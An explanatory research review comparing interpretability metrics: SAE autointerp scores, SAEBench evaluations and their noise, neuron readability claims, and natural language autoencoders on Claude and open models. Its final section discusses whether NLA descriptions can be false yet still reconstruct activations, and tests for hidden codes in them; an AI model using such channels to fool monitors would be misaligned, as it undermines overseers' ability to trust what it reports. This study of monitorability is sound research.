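Using a random subject model tests whether the automated interpretability score depends on what the model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether it depends on what the SAE has learned, and their handicapped SAEs scored within 0.03 of normal ones. If a score barely changes in either test, a reader can learn almost nothing from a difference of a few hundredths between two companies' dictionaries.

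Some latents from trained models clearly do reflect learned computation. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to both text about the bridge and pictures of it, and there is no reason to expect a network with random weights to connect the two. The experiments with random networks are therefore stronger evidence against the average score than against the latents themselves. If a judge predicts a latent for one word and a latent for sarcasm equally well, they get equal scores, although only the sarcasm latent is evidence of something interesting in the model.

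Average scores would be more useful with a baseline. If the same method scores 0.60 on an untrained copy of the model, a score of 0.80 is stronger evidence of SAE quality than a score of 0.85 against a baseline of 0.84. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend that interpretability researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternative accounts of what the network is doing. Outsiders can compute such a baseline for Gemma or Qwen by randomising the weights, but doing the same for Claude or GPT-4 requires the architecture, which the developers do not disclose.

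### Does 90% of a model consist of readable neurons?

The largest recent dispute about interpretability figures concerns neurons rather than latents, but it raises the same measurement questions. Researchers train SAEs mainly because single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this impression was mostly wrong and that people can study neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire and previously launched OpenAI's work on automated interpretability, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

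His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-like shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann is the kind of near miss needed in the "stop" example, because the label "animal faces" would have predicted a response.

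IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Cammarata estimated from the audit that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be strongly positive or strongly negative has two poles.

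Many readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, which appears to come from OpenAI's simulation procedure. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the underlying count. GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Critics correctly objected that the two percentages measure different things. Cammarata also re-examined the old model, so we can see how much the method matters.

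| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Sample | All 307,200 | 500 at random | Preliminary audit |
| Requirement | A short explanation by GPT-4 captures over half of the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that qualifies | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

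On GPT-2 XL, the share rose by about 68 percentage points even though the weights didn't change. Random variation in which 500 neurons were chosen could account for only about 4 points either way. Most of the apparent progress from 1.7% to 90% therefore comes from a different requirement and from better tools (Cammarata used current AI systems). The published figures don't separate these two causes.

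The 2023 requirement was much harder to meet. GPT-4 had to find a short, correct explanation of the neuron and then use it to predict the neuron's activity on each token. A neuron with a single meaning could fail because GPT-4 didn't find that meaning, or because people have no word for what the neuron represents, a possibility OpenAI mentioned at the time. So the 1.7% isn't an estimate of how many neurons have a single meaning, because some of the other 98.3% may have one too.

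The 2026 requirement may be too easy to meet. Cammarata thinks that neurons start responding to related inputs as they learn, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts such related responses as one meaning. A simulator given the explanation "the letters *iy*" would predict no activation on "do it yourself", which would lower the neuron's score. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

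Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the share with a single job. A neuron that responded to French text with positive values and to numbers with negative ones would count as two poles with one job each, rather than as one neuron with two unrelated jobs. The 20-point difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B could therefore come from the unit counted, the model, or both.

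Goodfire published more systematic tests in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates descriptions of neurons by detection and simulation, among other methods, and compares neurons with randomly chosen directions. The random directions serve as a baseline, as random networks do for SAEs. If an arbitrary direction were as easy to describe as a neuron, readable descriptions wouldn't show that neurons are the model's natural units.

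At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap measured what each neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it active. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This percentage counts cases, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron could contribute one concept in one passage and a different one in the next without raising the percentage.

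Their work also shows a limit of explanations based on activating text. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" to the output both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Password cracking and scripture look unrelated, so a judge of the activating passages might call the neuron polysemantic, even though its effect is the same in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". SAE latents could mislead a judge in the same way, since the usual scores are based on when a latent is active and not on its effect on the output.

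A high share of readable units also doesn't mean that people can understand the whole model. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can take on a different role in combination. The number of neurons involved also grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could keep only its 320 most active neurons out of 4,096 in each layer's selected blocks with just a 2.9% rise in prediction loss. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

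If 90% of the neurons were readable in both a small model and a large one, the two models would have the same interpretability score. But if predicting a token took 1,000 neurons in the small model and 20,000 in the large one, anyone trying to explain a single prediction would have 100 unclear neurons to investigate in the small model and 2,000 in the large one.

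## Do SAEBench scores identify better dictionaries?

A latent can be easy to explain and still be useless. SAEBench, a public suite of eight evaluations, mostly tests whether latents are useful for tasks such as detecting a concept or removing it from the model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built it because researchers were comparing SAEs mainly by reconstruction and sparsity.

SAEBench scores can distinguish very different SAEs trained on the same model, but they are much worse at distinguishing similar ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of the evaluations can even favour the worse SAE. Scores are even harder to compare across models, because any dictionary will detect a concept more easily if the subject model represents it clearly.

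### The eight evaluations

**Loss recovered** compares the subject model's prediction loss when the activation is unmodified, replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, and set to zero. If the losses are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, zeroing the activation raises the loss by 10 and using the reconstruction raises it by 0.2, so loss recovered is 98%.

**Automated interpretability** measures how well a model can use an explanation of a latent to detect which passages activate it. GPT-4o-mini writes explanations for 1,000 live latents, then judges 14 passages for each latent, of which four activate it and ten are random. A judge that rejected every passage would be right about ten times in 14, so it would score about 0.71 without using the explanation.

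**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept that people have labelled, such as a text's language or its author's profession. For each of 35 yes-or-no questions, the evaluator averages every latent's activity over each text and picks the *k* latents whose averages differ most between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts. The evaluator then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those latents alone and measures its accuracy on new texts. If *k* is 1, a high score means a single latent tracks the concept.

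In **feature absorption**, a latent for a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent already represents that feature. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might be active on 95% of such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves that the usual sparsity constraints favor absorption. Suppose reconstructing the activation for "short" requires 3 units along the "starts with S" direction and 4 along a perpendicular direction for the rest of the word's meaning. Two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. One latent pointing along the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Under TopK, the combined latent uses one of the *k* allowed active latents instead of two.

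To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each first letter on the subject model's own activations, without the SAE. Each probe gives a direction, such as one for "starts with S". For each word, they then calculate how much of that direction comes from the letter's main latents and how much from others. If the main latents supply 1 unit and the others 3, absorption for that word is 75%. SAEBench reports one minus the average absorption, so higher is better.

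**RAVEL** tests whether someone can edit one fact without disturbing others. The evaluator uses a trained mask to select latents, then copies their values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The disentanglement score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. A method that learned its own directions for the task scored 0.87, which serves as an upper reference point.

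**Unlearning** tests whether changing latents can remove hazardous biology knowledge from the model. The evaluator finds latents that are often active on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score is the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology questions among the settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.

In **spurious correlation removal (SCR)**, the evaluator trains a biased probe to tell professors from nurses, using texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the probe can rely on gender. The evaluator then sets the *N* latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the probe on balanced texts. If this raises the probe's accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a probe trained without the bias reaches 90%, the SAE has closed half of the gap and scores 0.5.

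**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains one probe for each of several classes, such as five professions, then zeroes the *N* latents that matter most to one class's probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If the dentist probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of 4, the score is 0.16.

### Results for more than 200 SAEs

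Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0s from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in scores.

SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other evaluations. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE. It is trained to reconstruct each activation from a small group of latents alone, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts.

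At L0s between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues reported a margin of 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. But Matryoshka SAEs recovered less loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so someone choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected them.

Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead above an L0 of 200, and their advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work. Whatever the cause, the best type of SAE on one model may not be the best on another, so results on Gemma can't establish which type would suit Claude or GPT-4.

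Wider dictionaries recovered more loss and had higher interpretability scores, but for most SAE types absorption grew worse and SCR scores fell. Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries followed the same pattern up to 1 million latents. Part of the decline in the first set could come from training, since the wide SAEs saw no more text than the narrow ones. If the pattern continues at larger widths, the much wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 could reconstruct well but still fragment concepts badly, and readers couldn't tell from the published figures.

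Scores also depend on L0. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at L0s above 400, while interpretability was often better at low L0s. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing each type of SAE at several L0s between 20 and 200, because a single pair of SAEs might differ only in sparsity.

### The same SAE, tested five times

An SAE's score can change when the evaluator repeats a test, because each run may use different texts and latents or train its probes differently. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, measured this variation by running each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

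If a score's standard deviation between runs is *s*, the difference between two scores, each from a single run, has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Five runs give a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin multiplies *s*√2 by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The result is 3.93*s*, a gap that two equally good SAEs would exceed 5% of the time.

| Score | Average over five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
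|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
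| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

The 113-dataset version of sparse probing was added to SAEBench after the suite was published. It uses many more datasets than the original version and tunes each probe separately to limit overfitting. With one latent, it can detect a difference about a ninth as large as the original can.

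TPP scores are much noisier relative to their size. At the standard setting of 10 latents, the score averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. By Chanin's formula, two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.04, which is more than the average score. Averaging five runs for each SAE would cut these thresholds by more than half, but it can't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

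### Scores during training

An SAE normally improves as it trains, so a good measure of quality should rise during training. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the tests on 28 snapshots of each SAE. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell when the test removed 500 latents. Even at SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the scores of the two BatchTopK SAEs fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

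These four SAEs were deliberately very different. Researchers more often want to compare small changes to one design, so Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. Chanin trained each variant three times from different random starts to separate the effect of the design from chance.

Only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin computed (many evaluations produce several) clearly separated the four variants, meaning that the choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in the score. Pure noise would pass that threshold less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were basic measurements: mean squared error, variance explained, the similarity in direction between activation and reconstruction, and the share of live latents. The other three were RAVEL's disentanglement score and 113-dataset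 probing with one latent and with five. The variant accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the two probing scores.

Which SAE came out best also depended on the score used. Chanin measured agreement between scores by rank correlation, which is +1 when two scores put the SAEs in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. A researcher who tested a small improvement with the whole suite could therefore find that it did better on one score but not on another.

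### Checking scores against known features

A stable score can still measure something other than quality. To test this, Chanin used 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with 16,384 known features. There were five types of SAE, with seven L0s per type, and every SAE had 4,096 latents. They were deliberately narrower than the true dictionary because SAEs for real language models probably are too.

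The main measure of true quality pairs latents with true features and averages how closely their directions match. Chanin then built artificial versions of three evaluations. A probing task might involve detecting whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is, since a human concept may not match a single feature. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true quality, using features common enough for SAEs of this width to learn.

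| Test | Latents used | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 |
| Probing for a combination of features | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.48 / +0.68 / +0.87 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

TPP was unrelated to true quality at its standard setting of 10 latents. When Chanin used rare features that the SAEs were too narrow to learn, the correlation was higher, at +0.42, though it should have been about zero.

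SCR did reasonably well with 10 latents, but with 500 it tended to rank better SAEs lower. Chanin tested a perfect dictionary made from the true features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even with 10 latents. When Chanin changed how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strength varied, the correlation for 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, although each check used only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends avoiding both TPP and SCR.

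Sparse probing did best, but it has two weaknesses. It can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones: when probes for a single feature used 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing also doesn't test the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction, the 113-dataset score stayed at 0.881 and the automated interpretability score didn't change either. RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, because that test puts the edited reconstruction back into the model.

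An SAE could therefore be excellent for detecting concepts but useless for steering, and the most reliable score in the suite wouldn't show it. Publishing a probing score together with a RAVEL score would cover both uses.

The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP. But they have some support from SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs best matched the known features.

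Chanin's evidence has gaps. The snapshots all come from one layer of one language model, Gemma 2 2B, and the four similar SAEs were trained on only 300 million tokens, so they may not have finished improving. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text or a real model, so Chanin could not check them against known features. The audit leaves out absorption and unlearning. Chanin repeated the noise measurements on three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and found a similar pattern, but for some scores the standard deviation differed by a factor of about two. The smallest reliable differences are therefore only approximate for other dictionaries.

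### Comparing scores from different models

Those repeated measurements provide SAEBench scores for three families of open models. Each figure below is an average of five runs.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width (latents, approximate) | 32,000 | 16,000 | 65,000 | 32,000 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.724 | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.782 |
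| Automated interpretability | 0.868 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.128 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.121 |

The SAE for GPT-2 small scores lowest on both kinds of probing and highest on interpretability. The SAE for Llama scores highest on one kind of probing and third on the other. Most of these gaps are too large to be noise between runs, but they don't show which dictionary is better, because the subject models differ too.

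A probe can only find information that the subject model represents. If a larger model represents sarcasm more clearly than a small one, a sarcasm probe will do better on the larger model's latents, even if the two dictionaries are equally good. Comparing each probe with one trained on the same model's raw activations helps separate the effect of the model from that of the dictionary. In this invented example, the latent and raw-activation probes answer the same yes-or-no question, so random guessing is right half the time.

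| | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on SAE latents | 76% | 85% |
| Probe on raw activations | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy lost by using the SAE | 4 points | 10 points |
| Share of the improvement over guessing that remains | 26 of 30 points (87%) | 35 of 45 points (78%) |

The closed model's SAE scores 9 points higher but loses more of what its model represents, so a reader who saw only the first row would choose the wrong dictionary.

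Karvonen and colleagues measured a gap of this kind between a trained copy of Pythia-1B and a copy with random weights. Probes on the raw activations were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. In the same experiment, SAEs for the random model got higher TPP scores than SAEs for the trained one, which they attribute to the random model's weaker probes. They warn that they designed the suite to compare SAEs trained on the same model.

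The raw-activation probe gives an approximate upper limit, but a fair comparison also needs a lower limit. Chanin's SAE with random weights and a normal L0 scored 0.745 on the 113 datasets, compared with 0.881 for the real SAE. Measuring improvement from 50% would therefore include a large gain that random directions also achieve. SCR already divides by the gain from an unbiased probe, but that correction doesn't fix the faults Chanin found.

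Karvonen and colleagues tested only open models. The main published accounts of SAEs for closed models contain no SAEBench scores, and the accounts for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 appeared before the suite existed. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's set of 61 classification tasks, but OpenAI compared GPT-4's latents only with single entries of the residual stream, which are a weak baseline. Comparing the latents with a probe on the whole activation would show how much of GPT-4's knowledge they captured.

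### SAEs against simpler methods

If SAEs find a model's real concepts, they should help with practical tasks, and detecting a concept is one of the most useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs on this task across 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. The reliable version of sparse probing in SAEBench comes from this paper.

They imagined a practitioner who trains several kinds of ordinary probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added probes on SAE latents to the options and checked whether the chosen probe did better on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

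Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes with very few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, and found no meaningful improvement on average. They chose these hard conditions because a small set of meaningful latents might leave less room for overfitting. The SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5, but scored 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French.

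Anthropic's researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the comparison method may explain this. Their SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too. Anthropic's result also came from a single dataset, which might have been one of the few that favour SAEs.

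Results on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, suggest that the SAEs are at least partly at fault. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ordinary probes to detect each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the latents of the best SAEs. These data fit the SAEs' assumptions by design, so a mismatch between those assumptions and real models can't explain the gap.

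Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Most of these designs had improved the balance between reconstruction and sparsity, but this brought little measurable benefit for probing.

Steering is another practical test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that leaves out the concept gets 0. Steering with SAEs did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than steering with a direction obtained by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average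 with it.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority after negative results of its own. Those results came from a safety-relevant probing task, and Chanin describes them as consistent with the other findings on probing and steering. Google continued to work on SAEs, though, and released Gemma Scope 2 the same year.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions of the latents. They replaced the automated descriptions with users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each tag, such as "baseball", they looked for a latent that was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and few tokens in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench*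 had used one strength for all latents.

With these labels, Gemma Scope SAEs came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench* instead of measuring it on their own tags. Prompting scored higher on their tags than in *AxBench*, perhaps because the tags were simpler concepts, so LoRA might have scored higher too. Their method also needs labelled examples, which someone could use to train a simpler alternative.

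Their result shows that a low score on a practical task can come from bad labels or badly chosen latents as well as from a bad dictionary. It also suggests that L0 is a poor predictor of usefulness, since steering worked about equally well with high-L0 and low-L0 SAEs.

These benchmarks may miss evidence from safety audits that SAEs are useful. Anthropic changed Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour by steering with an SAE latent. Kantamneni and colleagues cite three other cases in which researchers successfully used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, find unwanted features in a model of human preferences and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each of these studies examined a single example in detail, and some compared SAEs with simpler methods more carefully than others did.

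An auditor also may not know what to look for. Training a probe requires examples of the concept, but browsing an SAE's latents does not. Kantamneni and colleagues found a case of this in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, but many of the sentences that activated it were labelled "grammatical". When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. But the probe also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences, so it could have led the researchers to the bad labels too.

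SAEBench doesn't measure this kind of discovery, because its practical tests all start from concepts that someone chose in advance. Anthropic's audits also started partly from such concepts. Comparing the SAE with an ordinary probe trained on the same pairs of contrasting texts would show how much the SAE added.

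## Has the same method been measured on both closed and open models?

Researchers have published results on both closed and open models for a few methods, though not for SAEBench. Anthropic trained natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words, on three Claude models and several open ones. It also used cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and other researchers have built similar tools for open models. OpenAI used the same SAE recipe on GPT-2 small and GPT-4.

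These cases are good evidence that a method works on both kinds of model, but weak evidence about which it works better on, because the text and the amount of training usually changed along with the subject model.

### Rebuilding an activation from a description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) represents an activation with a short text instead of an SAE's list of active latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the subject model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. It reads the description and outputs a vector meant to be as close as possible to the original activation.

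An NLA can be scored on variance explained, although it has no dictionary or L0. Anthropic scales every activation to length 1, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and uses the mean activation as the baseline.

Training has two stages. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Anthropic first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. Anthropic then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After this fine-tuning, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

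In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely reproduce the original, while the reconstructor also keeps learning. The NLAs that Anthropic evaluated explained 60% to 80% of the variance by the end of training. This score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same number of points. One NLA may therefore score higher than another only because it was trained for longer.

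### Scores for Claude and for open models

Anthropic trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using the same data and a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. During training, the two Haiku models had similar scores, while Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout. Anthropic chose the training budget and settings separately for each model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a controlled comparison. Outside researchers later repeated the method on an open model and reported a score of 61% for Opus.

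The company also released NLAs for four open models, which are listed in kitft's *NLA Models* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Three of the scores appear in the descriptions published with the models: 75.2% for Qwen2.5-7B (kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*), 76.3% for Gemma 3 27B (kitft, *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*) and 80% for Llama 3.3 70B (Featherless, *kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av*, 2026).

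Other people have trained NLAs too. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the pseudonymous ceselder, reports a score that rose from 53% to about 78% during reinforcement learning. *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, also by ceselder, reports only 51% to 55% on a Google model of similar size.

| Subject model | Trained by | Layer | Variance explained | Text used for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
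| Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 | Anthropic | Two-thirds through | Between 60% and 80% | Not given with the figure |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Two-thirds through | About 61% | Not given with the figure |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic | 20 | 75.2% | Training data, half chat and half web pages |
| Gemma 3 27B | Anthropic | 41 | 76.3% | Same as for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Anthropic | 53 | 80% | Same as for Qwen2.5-7B |
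| Qwen3.6-27B | ceselder | 42 | About 78% | Held-out text |
| Gemma-4-26B | ceselder | 20 | 51% to 55% | 20 held-out prompts |

Anthropic's three scores for open models are 14 to 19 points higher than its score for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean the open models are easier to describe, because the training text differed. About 95% of it was ordinary pretraining-style text for the Claude models, while chat made up half of the activations in reinforcement learning for the open models. The open-model scores were also measured on the data used in training, which may inflate them.

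Training also affects the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a run on Gemma 3 27B whose score rose from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The same team's released NLA for that model scores 76.3%, about five points higher.

The two independent runs differ by more than 20 points, which is more than the whole range in Anthropic's paper. The same person trained both, on models of similar size and at a similar relative depth. But the Qwen run used roughly five times as many prompts per step and continued for longer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the subject model. The choice of prompts also affects the score. The Gemma NLA explained about 44% of the variance on fresh batches of training text and up to 55% on the 20 fixed test prompts.

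Even with identical training and text, scores from different models would not be directly comparable, because the formula measures error relative to a baseline that varies by model. The baseline is the error from always predicting the mean, which equals one minus the squared length of the mean when every activation has length 1. For Gemma-4-26B, ceselder gives a baseline of 0.627, so a score of 55% corresponds to a squared error of about 0.28. In an invented model whose activations point in more varied directions, with a baseline of 0.9, the same squared error would give a score of 69%. The description of the Qwen3.6 NLA includes the same warning and advice to compare scores only within one model and layer, in a part that ceselder labels as written by Claude.

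Model size has no clear effect in these results. Among Anthropic's open-model NLAs, the score rises from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one. Among the Claude models, Opus scores lower than the smaller Haiku models. Training budgets could explain both patterns. A larger subject model also means a larger NLA, because the verbalizer and reconstructor are copies of the subject model, whereas an SAE's developer chooses its width.

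A lower score doesn't necessarily mean less useful descriptions, either. The Opus 4.6 NLA did best on four of Anthropic's five tests of whether descriptions contained information the activation should hold. Anthropic points out that this result is also hard to interpret because the Claude models differ.

### An outside replication on Qwen

Anthropic released its training code, and outside researchers used it to train an NLA on the open model Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. They reached 70%, compared with Anthropic's 75%, and attribute the difference to the smaller dataset. This replication is the best confirmation of any figure in this section. It can't confirm the Claude scores, but it makes it less likely that Anthropic's method of calculating them has a serious error.

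The replication also tested what the score means by training a second NLA after asking Claude for false statements about each passage instead of sensible guesses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one. Another Claude model checked the descriptions against the passages and judged 0.7% of the second NLA's claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the normal one's.

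False descriptions might lead back to the right activation because a few true details are enough. Even when Claude was asked to invent things, it nearly always quoted the passage's last token correctly, and the description of that token matters most for reconstruction. Another possibility is that the false statements vary systematically with the passage. If the verbalizer always wrote "Portuguese fishing villages" for texts about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor could learn the connection.

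Slava Chalnev independently invented a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did, so a description can identify an activation without conveying much about it.

The same problem appears when comparing models. According to the replication, claims in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 descriptions were accurate 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of a text and 24% when they concerned a detail. The replication's Qwen NLA reconstructed activations better (70% of variance explained, against 61%) but had a far smaller share of plausible claims. The judges and texts were different, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Still, ranking the two NLAs by variance explained would probably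 put the less truthful one first.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes caused only small losses in variance explained, so the reconstructor relies mostly on what the text means. This doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false statement keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

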